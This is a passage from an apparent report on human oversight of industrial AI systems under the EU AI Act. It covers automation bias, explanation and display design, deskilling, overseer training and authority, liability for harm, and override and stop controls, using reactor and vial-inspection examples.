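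*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online volunteers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the volunteers 75.5%, so experience gave only a little protection against wrong suggestions. People who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on these questions. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect.

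Together, these results suggest that explanations are more useful when they point to something the person can verify in the time available. For example, a shift engineer can look up the sample if the explanation is "The 14:10 laboratory sample showed 71% conversion, and the target is 78%", but has little to check if the output is only "Raise the temperature because conversion is low".

The vial inspector's display should show the unmarked photograph next to the heat map. A bright patch on the vial's neck can draw the eye away from a crack in its base, and if the AI misses a defect, an empty heat map may look like proof that the vial is sound.

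### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is useful if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the outputs marked "90% confident" are right. The person can then spend more time on the doubtful ones. The "undecided" option in draft Annex 22 also depends on calibration, because the factory must choose a confidence level below which the system sends the vial to an inspector.

A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model since surpassed by newer ones, on questions about facts, long documents and deception. The model's confidence scores were spread similarly across right and wrong answers, so no cut-off could reliably separate the two. An image classifier may not have the same fault, but a factory should compare the classifier's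 stated confidence with actual results before showing those scores to anyone.

Even a calibrated model can give a wrong output with high confidence when its input is wrong. The reactor's faulty thermometer sends the model a normal-looking reading, so a high confidence figure can't replace a warning that two instruments disagree.

### Showing the answer before or after the person forms a view

An engineer who sees the AI's figure of 84 °C first may look for reasons why it is right. If the engineer makes an estimate first, there are two judgements to compare, and a large difference is a reason to investigate. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) lists the order of these steps among the choices that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to hide.

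Asking for the person's view first also makes their reliance on the AI measurable. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction, and could then switch. The researchers counted switching to a wrong prediction as over-reliance and failing to switch to a correct one as under-reliance. A plant could measure how often its engineers do each.

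There is less evidence on which order leads to better decisions in a plant. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) points out that most controlled studies measure only whether people accept a suggestion after seeing it, and that many use online workers on unfamiliar tasks. The control-room experiments discussed below didn't vary the order.

Reviewers still need an independent view when they are shown several AI answers at once. Xu and colleagues gave participants a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, to the questions on which it was least confident. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The suggestions helped people adopt good answers much more than they helped them reject bad ones. Accuracy improved by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance.

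At the reactor, the engineer has time to choose "raise", "hold" or "lower" before seeing each recommendation. If engineers were asked to choose only when the AI recommends a change, they would know from being asked that it had recommended one, so they should sometimes be asked when it recommends no change. The inspector has 40 seconds for each undecided vial and could study the plain photograph for a few seconds before the heat map appears. Some people will cling to their first answer, and the plant should also watch for that.

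### Access to plant data

Three papers report what happens when operators in a simulated control room get AI advice. The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 alarms. Participants dealt with a failed pressure control, a failed nitrogen supply, and a cooling fault that threatened to overheat the reactor while many alarms sounded at once. The AI system identified the fault, warned of the consequences and gave a short list of steps. The papers come from one research project and probably share many of their participants, so their results aren't independent.

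*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 people who used an AI system with 23 who didn't. Most were chemical engineering students. With AI, the average time to the first correct control action fell from 276 to 107 seconds for the pressure fault and from 267 to 63 seconds for the nitrogen fault. During the alarm flood, it fell from 190 to 117 seconds, but that difference could be due to chance, and overall performance was no better.

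When the researchers asked about the state of the plant during the exercise, the AI group scored significantly lower on monitoring and intervention. But when participants rated their own awareness afterwards, the groups didn't differ significantly, so the AI group apparently hadn't noticed that they had lost track of part of the process.

Eye-tracking in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) suggests why. People with AI support focused on its suggestion and the control they had to adjust. They looked less at the written procedure and opened fewer of the detailed plant displays. The plant recovered about equally well in both groups. The two papers disagree on overall performance. Abbas and colleagues averaged performance across all three faults and rated the group without AI higher, whereas Mietkiewicz and colleagues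 found an advantage for the AI group on the two simpler faults.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared 92 people in four groups. The first had no extra support, the second had prioritised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of these plus AI advice. Adding the AI improved performance on the two simpler faults. In the alarm flood, the only significant change was that people acknowledged more alarms. This time the AI made no significant difference to how many plant displays people opened, so it remains unsettled whether AI advice keeps operators from looking at the plant.

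Prioritising the alarms, without any AI advice, did reduce errors in the alarm flood, although accuracy on another measure was worse. If the aim is to make a plant's most dangerous situations safer, prioritising alarms may be a better first step than adding a recommender. Experienced operators might behave differently from students in all of these tests, because they know the plant better but also have more time to grow used to good advice.

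These findings are a reason to put the evidence beside the recommendation rather than on a screen the engineer has to open. For the reactor, that evidence includes the current setting, the temperature trend, a reading from a thermometer the AI doesn't use, the cooling flow, and the time of the last laboratory sample. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also suggest a "what if" display showing the likely effect of following the advice. They recommend that operators follow the ordinary procedure when they have time and rely on the AI's shorter list when they don't.

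### An independent second calculation

An engineer can't judge some numerical outputs just by looking at them, but can compare them with the result of a second calculation that uses a different method.

The formaldehyde simulator contained a simple version of this. One part of the AI system, a model built largely from physical equations, worked out an acceptable range for a setting. Another part, trained by trial and error, proposed an exact value. The operator saw the value if it was inside the range, and otherwise saw only the range. For the pressure fault, the range was 4 to 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour and the proposed value was 5.6.

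Mietkiewicz and colleagues didn't test this safeguard separately, so nobody knows how many errors it caught. Both parts also used data on the same process, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both at once. Their physical model took a lot of work to build, and they concede that a detailed model of a whole plant would be hard to make.

A calculation from different instruments can catch a sensor fault. Suppose the reactor's display shows a steady 75 °C, at which the reaction should release 40 kilowatts of heat, and that this figure doubles with every 10 °C. Cooling water flows through the jacket at 2 kilograms a second and warms by 6.8 °C on the way. Each kilogram takes up 4.18 kilojoules per degree, so the water is removing

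2 × 4.18 × 6.8 ≈ 57 kilowatts.

That is the heat the reaction would release at 80 °C, which suggests the thermometer reads five degrees too low. A stronger feed could also explain the extra heat. Either way, the engineer has a good reason to refuse more heating until someone finds the cause.

For a design document, such as a relief valve sizing calculation, the checker should start from the plant's own data rather than the figures in the AI's report. A short hand calculation of the approximate size can be a better check than a second detailed answer from the same AI model.

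### When a person and an AI do better together

On average, confidence figures and explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

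People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended most on which was better to begin with. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

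The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a performance loss when people chose between fixed options, as both the shift engineer and the vial inspector do. They showed a gain when people created something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance.

The Siemens result, in which workers with heat maps slightly outperformed a very accurate AI, is an exception to the general pattern. The average across experiments therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless. It combines results from good and bad explanations, many of the experiments used students or online workers, and it leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone.

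Another option is to divide the work between the person and the AI, as when a vial line sends the inspector only the vials the AI leaves undecided. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but too uncertain to rely on.

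### When the AI is more accurate than the person

Wilson and colleagues conclude from the Vaccaro results that better AI models may actually lead to poorer outcomes once a person is added. A short calculation shows how. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The person overrules a share *h* of these wrong outputs and a share *f* of the correct ones. If each output is a simple pass or reject, the share of wrong final decisions is

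*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The person reduces the number of errors only if *eh* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. The rates that Senoner and colleagues measured at Siemens give these results:

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overruled (*h*) | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct outputs overruled (*f*) | 6.5% | 1.4% |
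| Final errors per 200 boards (AI alone: 5) | About 13 | About 3 |
| AI error rate below which the person adds errors | About 7% | About 1.4% |

The AI's actual error rate was 2.5%, so a better display turned a harmful check into a useful one without any change to the AI. But if the AI's error rate fell to 1% and the workers' rates stayed the same, even the workers with heat maps would add more errors than they removed.

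Xu and colleagues also found little room for improvement on their questions, because the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of them. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to just under 78%. Choosing between them by stated confidence achieved 69.3%.

In a dangerous process, however, some errors are worse than others, and a simple count ignores this. The radiologists with heat maps made about twice as many errors as the AI alone, but they missed fewer lesions. Per 50 X-rays, they missed about 0.7 lesions and wrongly flagged about ten healthy X-rays, while the AI missed two lesions and wrongly flagged three healthy X-rays. On these figures, involving the radiologists is worthwhile if missing a lesion is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

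For the reactor, the two kinds of error differ far more in the harm they do. Suppose one recommended change in 10,000 is hazardous, as in the risk sum above, and the engineer catches 90% of these but also rejects 5% of the sound ones. The check is worthwhile if accepting a hazardous setting does more than about 560 times as much damage as needlessly keeping the old one. Since a hazardous setting could kill someone and keeping the old one usually lowers yield only a little, the engineer should keep checking the recommendations even though the AI is right far more often.

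This depends on the engineer still catching hazardous settings when they almost never appear, and a plant can find that out only by testing. It also helps if the engineer has information the AI lacks, such as that a maintenance crew is working on the cooling pump. An engineer who sees only the AI's data, and is worse than the AI at interpreting it, can add little.

### The puzzle in Article 14(4)(b)

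Article 14(4)(b) will require providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, from December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems. It is unclear why legislators asked for awareness of the bias rather than a reduction in it. In the control-room experiment, people rated their own awareness as normal while their answers showed that they had lost track of the plant. This is a reason not to rely on people to notice their own lapses.

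Laux and Ruschemeier believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they raise several objections to how it does so. Psychologists treat automation bias largely as a problem of attention. It depends on tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and screen design, and knowing about the bias changes none of these. There is also a real danger that providers will treat the duty as a notice requirement and just add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual.

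The duty also falls only on the provider, when the plant should at least share it. The provider designs the screen, but the plant decides how many screens one engineer must watch and for how long. Article 26, which sets out the plant's duties, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that a plant would also have to enable awareness of automation bias as far as it controls the causes.

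Enforcement would also be difficult. One wrong acceptance doesn't prove bias, because a careful engineer can make the same mistake. An authority would need a pattern of decisions and would probably rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what was on the screen and how long each decision took. The authority would also need to know the right decision, which is easier to establish for a cracked vial than for a job applicant.

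Article 14 names only automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. People can also distrust a good algorithm, which is known as *algorithm aversion*. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance. At Siemens, the workers without heat maps made most of their mistakes by overruling correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may design systems that encourage people to correct too much, while the deployer bears the consequences of the resulting errors. They also suggest a possible justification, that legislators may prefer occasional human error to a gradual shift of decisions to machines.

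Laux and Ruschemeier themselves draw the best reply to the main criticism from Article 14. Paragraph 1 requires that people be able to oversee the system *effectively*. If awareness alone doesn't achieve that, the provider must do more, using proportionate measures supported by research. On this reading, a warning in the manual would not be enough for a reactor recommender whose engineers accept every recommendation within two seconds.

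The broader reading is more convincing, although no court has confirmed it. Point (b) is one item in a list that serves the general duty of effectiveness, and point (c) separately requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly, which covers much of what a good display does. A provider could still object that legislators chose the weaker wording deliberately. An earlier opinion of the European Parliament, which Laux and Ruschemeier quote, called for safety by design and training to "overcome" automation bias, while the final text requires only awareness.

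Vague wording has an advantage here, because the research doesn't support one remedy for every system. A law that required heat maps would have helped the Siemens workers but wouldn't have helped the radiologists catch wrong outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. They think testing each oversight arrangement for bias could be the "gold standard", but expect legislators to find it too expensive to require everywhere. As an alternative, they suggest a checklist reviewed by psychologists.

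Until such a standard exists, a provider can't know how large a reduction in automation bias would satisfy the law. It can still test two displays with operators from the plants that will use them, count how many wrong outputs the operators accept and how many correct ones they reject with each display, and keep the results. Those results would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a signed statement that every operator has read about automation bias.

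## Choosing, training and protecting the people who decide

Even with a well-tested display, human oversight can fail if the engineer has forgotten how to run the reactor by hand or has only ten seconds for each recommendation. The provider can't prevent either problem, because the plant hires the staff and sets the shifts. Article 26 of the AI Act therefore makes the deployer, here the plant, responsible for this part of oversight. Under paragraph 2, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the Omnibus did not change the duty's wording.

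Many companies assume that an organisational chart is enough, according to IAPP. A chart shows who is responsible for the reactor, but not whether that person could spot a drifting thermometer. Paragraph 3 lets the plant organise its own staff, so it could rotate the job among four engineers or hire a specialist, but anyone it chooses must have the necessary competence.

The Act doesn't define "necessary". In its article *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the German electrical engineering association VDE expects the planned European standard to require that providers' instructions for use list the competences an overseer needs. Until the standard is final, a plant can ask the provider for such a list before buying.

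### Informing the workforce

Article 26(7), which applies from the same dates, requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. In the European Commission's copy of the article, the affected workers are those who "will be subject to the use" of the system. This wording fits software that ranks or schedules staff better than a reactor recommender, and it is unclear whether an engineer who receives recommendations is "subject to" them. A cautious employer would inform the shift engineers and the maintenance crew who work beside the vessel.

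The employer has to inform workers but doesn't need their agreement, though other laws can require more. The EU's framework directive on health and safety at work makes employers consult workers about new technology. In Germany, works councils also have a say over equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Software that records how quickly each engineer accepts a recommendation could well qualify, so a German plant should talk to its works council before it starts measuring its overseers.

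### What remains of the AI literacy duty

Article 4 sets a separate duty on *AI literacy*, the knowledge and skills people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The duty has applied since 2 February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it probably already covers the vial line.

Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (quoted in Data Protection Report, 2025). Since July 2026, under a European Union amendment, they have only had to "support the development" of that literacy and need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Legislators said the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

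The AI literacy duty is still compulsory, and employers must still take account of what their staff know and where they will use the system. Giving office and control room staff the same training video would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The European Commission warned in its *AI Literacy* questions and answers, published in 2025 under the old wording, that asking staff to read the instructions might not be enough. According to the Commission, national market surveillance authorities enforce the article. They will now find it harder to prove a breach by a company that offered some relevant training.

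The softer wording doesn't carry over to Article 26(2). A plant could satisfy Article 4 with a good course that some engineers fail, but it couldn't then put one of those engineers in charge of overseeing a high-risk reactor system. (High-risk safety systems in machinery are outside both articles, because the Act applies only a few of its provisions to them.)

### Competence means being able to work without the AI

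An engineer who has no idea what temperature they would have chosen can't tell that a recommendation of 84 °C is wrong. Overseeing a task therefore requires nearly the same competence as doing it. A good AI system makes that competence harder to maintain, because it takes over the work that gives people practice.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in process plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch the system and take over when it fails, but the skills needed to take over fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions. After a long period of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own correction. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more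 skill than usual.

People also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the operators of the time were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which the next generation would never acquire. The most successful automated plants, where people rarely need to step in, might therefore need to spend the most on training. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

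### How much skill people lose

The most widely discussed measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool. The researchers compared procedures done without the tool in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% after (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

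However, the patients in the two periods differed, and the researchers adjusted for only some of the differences. They also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

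A larger study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo, Ide and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years and analysed 4,712 procedures, half of them without AI. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the tool arrived became better at finding them unaided, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. A journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the system.

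Doctors in both studies still did some procedures without AI, so regular practice alone doesn't explain why the results differ. Engineers in a plant where the AI is always on may get no such practice, and neither study covered that situation.

Research on skills in general gives more reason for concern. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which skills declined by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then score below about 92% of people fresh from training. Skills that depend on thinking and accuracy faded faster than physical ones.

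New staff may never acquire the skill. In a randomised trial published by the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a later test, and the others scored 67%. The gap was largest on finding errors in code, which is close to what an overseer does. InfoQ (2026) reports that, within the group that had the assistant, those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who let it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so part of that difference may come from the kind of person who delegates.

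*Borrowed or kept?* avoids this problem because the researchers assigned participants a way of working. Twenty minutes after a writing task, people who had adopted the AI's output reasoned worse unaided than people who had never used it, but those who had to commit to their own position first did not. This is another reason to have the shift engineer choose "raise", "hold" or "lower" before seeing the recommendation, although a result from one writing session may not hold over a year of shifts.

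### Keeping enough skill in reserve

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the AI Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. They built a mathematical model of an organisation that pays for training and practice and also bears the full cost of missed errors. It chooses the cheapest combination. The better its automated checker, the less human skill it keeps:

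| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These percentages come from a model with chosen parameters, so no plant should expect to match them exactly. The mechanism is still plausible, and it doesn't depend on anyone being careless. When the checker is excellent, people catch few additional errors after an extra hour of practice, so a manager who minimises average cost will cut that hour. A plant that wants its engineers to cope when the AI fails has to make that a separate requirement.

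Retraining after the failure comes too late. Suppose the team loses 10% of its skill each month and new training takes four months to have any effect. To stay above the required level until then, the team must start with

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37

times that level. If trainees already on a course will qualify sooner, the plant needs a smaller reserve.

Some regulators already require a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan cite the US rule that licensed reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In one study of 126 pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew an approach by hand. A plant that picks its overseers by seniority may therefore pick people who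 haven't run the process themselves for years.

Bainbridge would prefer operators to control the reactor manually for a short period in every shift. If that is too risky or expensive, the plant needs a simulator. A simple one can teach how the process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions.

### Training on cases where the AI is wrong

General courses about AI give limited protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a model. Johannes Walter of the German research institute ZEW makes a similar point about judges, in an interview with Andrews for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Judges have a great deal of legal training, but there is little research on what would help them weigh AI advice.

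Practice on the mistakes the system is likely to make is more promising, though not yet proven. A simulator session for shift engineers could contain 40 recommendations, eight of them wrong. One might be based on a drifting thermometer, another on an old laboratory sample, and a third might concern a product the developers never trained the model for. The trainer should explain each answer right after the engineer gives it. Most of the recommendations should be sound, and rejecting a sound one should also count as a mistake.

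Simulated faults should also develop over time, as they do in a real plant. Bainbridge notes that people who learn to recognise faults from still pictures aren't prepared for faults that show up only as a change. No simulator can include faults that nobody has thought of, so engineers should practise the plant's standard response to any setting they can't explain. Bainbridge warns against making the live system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

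### Authority without a penalty

Engineers who are formally allowed to stop production will hesitate if stopping harms their bonus or reputation. Suppose a halt costs the plant €50,000, and one type of doubtful reading signals real danger one time in ten. If engineers always stop, nine halts out of ten will look unnecessary afterwards. A manager who demands an explanation for each of the nine teaches engineers to wait for proof. Yet ten halts cost €500,000, so always stopping is cheaper if the accident would cost more than that, even before counting injuries.

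A plant can protect an engineer's final say over AI output with a few written rules. The engineer may reject a recommendation or halt the process without asking anyone and without proving that the AI was wrong. The plant excludes time lost to these halts when it calculates production bonuses. Someone outside the production department reviews the halts, and a mistaken halt made in good faith doesn't count against the engineer.

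The law offers only partial protection here. Under the framework directive, workers who face serious and imminent danger to themselves or others, and can't reach their superior, must be able to take steps to avert it. Their employer may not disadvantage them for this unless they acted carelessly. That rule doesn't protect an engineer who has only a vague doubt and can reach a manager by phone. EU aviation law has a broader principle called *just culture*, under which front-line staff aren't punished for decisions in line with their training and experience, though gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. The principle is part of the rules on reporting incidents, but a chemical plant could also apply it to staff who order a halt.

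### Support means time

Suppose the AI on the vial line sets aside one vial in 240 as undecided. The inspector then receives 600 in an eight-hour shift, or

8 × 3,600 / 600 = 48 seconds each.

The inspector doesn't really have 48 seconds, however. If breaks, handover and equipment tests take 90 minutes, 39 seconds remain. A proper check might take this long:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Study the plain photograph and form a view | 8 |
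| Pick up the vial and swirl it gently | 5 |
| Watch it in front of a white panel, then a black one | 10 |
| Compare it with the AI's heat map | 5 |
| Decide and record the reason | 7 |
| Total | 35 |

The ten seconds in front of the panels follow the European Pharmacopoeia, the official book of standards for medicines, and the other times are invented. The check just fits into the inspector's six and a half hours. But if one vial in ten is difficult and takes three minutes, the average rises to 49.5 seconds and the whole job to eight and a quarter hours. The inspector then has time for only about 470 vials, and the other 130 will be rushed unless the plant adds staff or lets them wait.

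If the same 600 outputs were reactor settings, checking each one against the other plant data could easily take four minutes. That adds up to 40 hours of work, enough for seven engineers. The actual recommender makes only 48 recommendations a shift, but checking them would still take more than three hours. A plant that introduces the system without taking other tasks away from the engineer has probably not given them the necessary support.

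An average also doesn't show the worst hours. If a lamp above the camera begins to fail and the number of undecided vials triples, the inspector has 16 seconds for each, just when something is wrong. Vials can wait in a tray, so the plant should let the queue grow instead of expecting the inspector to speed up.

People also need breaks from watching and time to prepare. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An engineer who comes from another job to approve one setting lacks that feel, so the plant should pay for an overlap between shifts.

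### The person who gets the blame

If a plant provides none of this, the log will still show that the engineer pressed "accept" at 14:12. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this engineer's position a *moral crumple zone*. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, lost control.

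The legal scholar Melanie Fink raises a similar concern about Article 14, using the phrase *liability sponge* for a person who bears legal responsibility for failures they had little chance of preventing. Whether the law works this way depends on the kind of liability.

The AI Act gives the individual overseer no duties. It fines companies, and the fines don't compensate anyone who was hurt. Once the Article 26 duties apply, a deployer that breaches them will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

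### Who pays when someone is hurt

For injured people, the most important change is the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which Member States must transpose by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, explicitly including software, without proof of negligence. It applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so a recommender that a plant installed in 2025 stays under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software.

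A claimant still has to show a defect, damage and a link between the two. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, emphasizes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the directive makes these easier to prove. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They can also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies, this last presumption might cover a recommender that nobody could oversee effectively. It would not apply to older models that are exempt from Article 14.

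Suppose a defective recommender proposes a dangerous setting, the engineer carelessly accepts it, and the accident injures a passer-by. Under the directive, the engineer's fault doesn't reduce what the supplier owes the passer-by. This rule is a strong answer to the liability sponge. If the accident injures the engineer, though, the court may reduce the award because of the engineer's carelessness. The supplier could also argue that there was no defect, since the instructions told the engineer to check. A court would also have to consider foreseeable use, and it is easy to foresee that an engineer will stop checking after months of good advice.

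The directive doesn't make the chemical plant liable merely for using the recommender, unless the plant has substantially modified it. Claims against the plant depend on national law, usually on negligence. The European Commission planned an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove but withdrew it in February 2025, as Bauer recounts. The vial manufacturer is liable to the patient whether the AI or the inspector missed the glass, because the contaminated vial is itself a defective product.

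Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. Under the framework directive, workers' own safety duties don't affect the employer's responsibility. National law also limits what an employer can recover from staff. Under German case law, for example, employees owe nothing for slight negligence, a share of the damage for ordinary negligence, and usually the full amount for gross negligence.

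| Who | Main route to liability | Effect of the overseer's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the AI system | Product liability | Doesn't reduce a bystander's claim if the system was defective |
| Chemical plant, as deployer and employer | Negligence; liability for its staff | Usually makes the plant liable |
| Vial manufacturer | Product liability for the vial | None |
| Individual overseer | Criminal law, professional discipline, sometimes negligence | Can make the person liable |

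In civil law, then, human overseers bear less of the liability than critics fear. Criminal law fits the critics' description better. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but also that Uber had done too little to prevent the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Only the driver faced criminal charges, but looking at a phone was the driver's own failure, so the case only partly fits the description of people being blamed for what they could not prevent.

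The share of harm a company bears from errors also affects how much skill it keeps. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that has the intermediate checker and bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all the harm. If a company can pass the blame to its engineers, it has less reason to train them.

A plant can protect its overseers by stating in their appointment what they are responsible for, and by paying for their legal defence unless they acted with gross negligence. After an accident, it can show several other engineers the screen the overseer saw, mixed in with ordinary cases and with the same time limit. If most of them also press "accept", the plant should change the system or the workload, because replacing the overseer would not fix the cause.

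## Overriding, reversing and stopping the system

An engineer who is free to refuse a recommendation still needs controls that put the refusal into effect. Points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4) will require providers of high-risk systems to make five actions possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I). Each of the first four actions in the table below sets the designers of the reactor system a different task, although the terms sound almost like synonyms.

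### What each action needs

| Action | What the engineer does | What the designers must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Not using the system | Runs a difficult start-up by hand | A switch that disconnects the AI, and an ordinary controller that works without it |
| Disregarding an output | Ignores a recommendation | A default that keeps the old setting |
| Overriding it | Enters 78 °C instead of the recommended 84 °C | A setting that stays until the engineer releases it |
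| Reversing it | Undoes a change from an hour ago | A record of proven settings, and a way to counter the physical effects |
| Halting in a safe state | Presses "stop" | A fallback that keeps the reactor cool |

The switch in the first row has to cut the AI's connection to the controller, not just close its window on the screen. The controller should take over at the current setting, so that the changeover doesn't cause a jump in temperature. The plant should also run the reactor in this manual mode regularly, because a mode that nobody has used for a year may no longer work.

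An engineer can disregard an output only if the system treats no response as a refusal. Where the engineer has only a 60-second veto, the setting takes effect unless they override it in time. Repetition can also wear people down. A system that repeats a refused recommendation every ten minutes will make it 48 times in an eight-hour shift, so it should wait until the plant data change before making it again.

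Overrides often fail because they don't last. For example, an engineer may set a temperature to 78 °C, only for the AI system to change it to 84 °C at its next update ten minutes later. An override should stay in force until a person ends it, and the screen should show it clearly so that the next shift knows about it.

Whether a person can reverse the system's output depends on what the plant has kept. On the vial line, an inspector can recover a wrongly rejected vial only if the machine puts rejects in numbered trays instead of a bin where they break. At the reactor, the engineer may need to add cooling as well as restore the old setting, to remove the heat that the wrong setting produced.

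ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 international specification on the controllability of AI systems, addresses similar issues. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, it emphasises observability, transfer of control, reaction to uncertainty, and verification of controllability. For the reactor, observability would mean that the display shows whether the AI, the engineer or the fallback controller is setting the temperature. Control has to transfer at a definite moment. If the AI system can't resolve a conflict between two thermometer readings, it should hand over to the fallback controller at once and call the engineer, because otherwise the reactor may go uncontrolled for a minute. Someone has to verify all this by pressing the switch and watching what the valves do.

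Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. Like ISO/IEC 42105, the specification gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

### Choosing the safe state

Suppose the stop button cuts the power to everything, including the cooling pump. The reactor is at 75 °C and, as in the earlier cooling-water calculation, releases 40 kilowatts, doubling with every 10 °C. If the vessel and its contents take up 10,000 kilojoules per degree, the temperature at first rises by

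40 / 10,000 = 0.004 °C per second,

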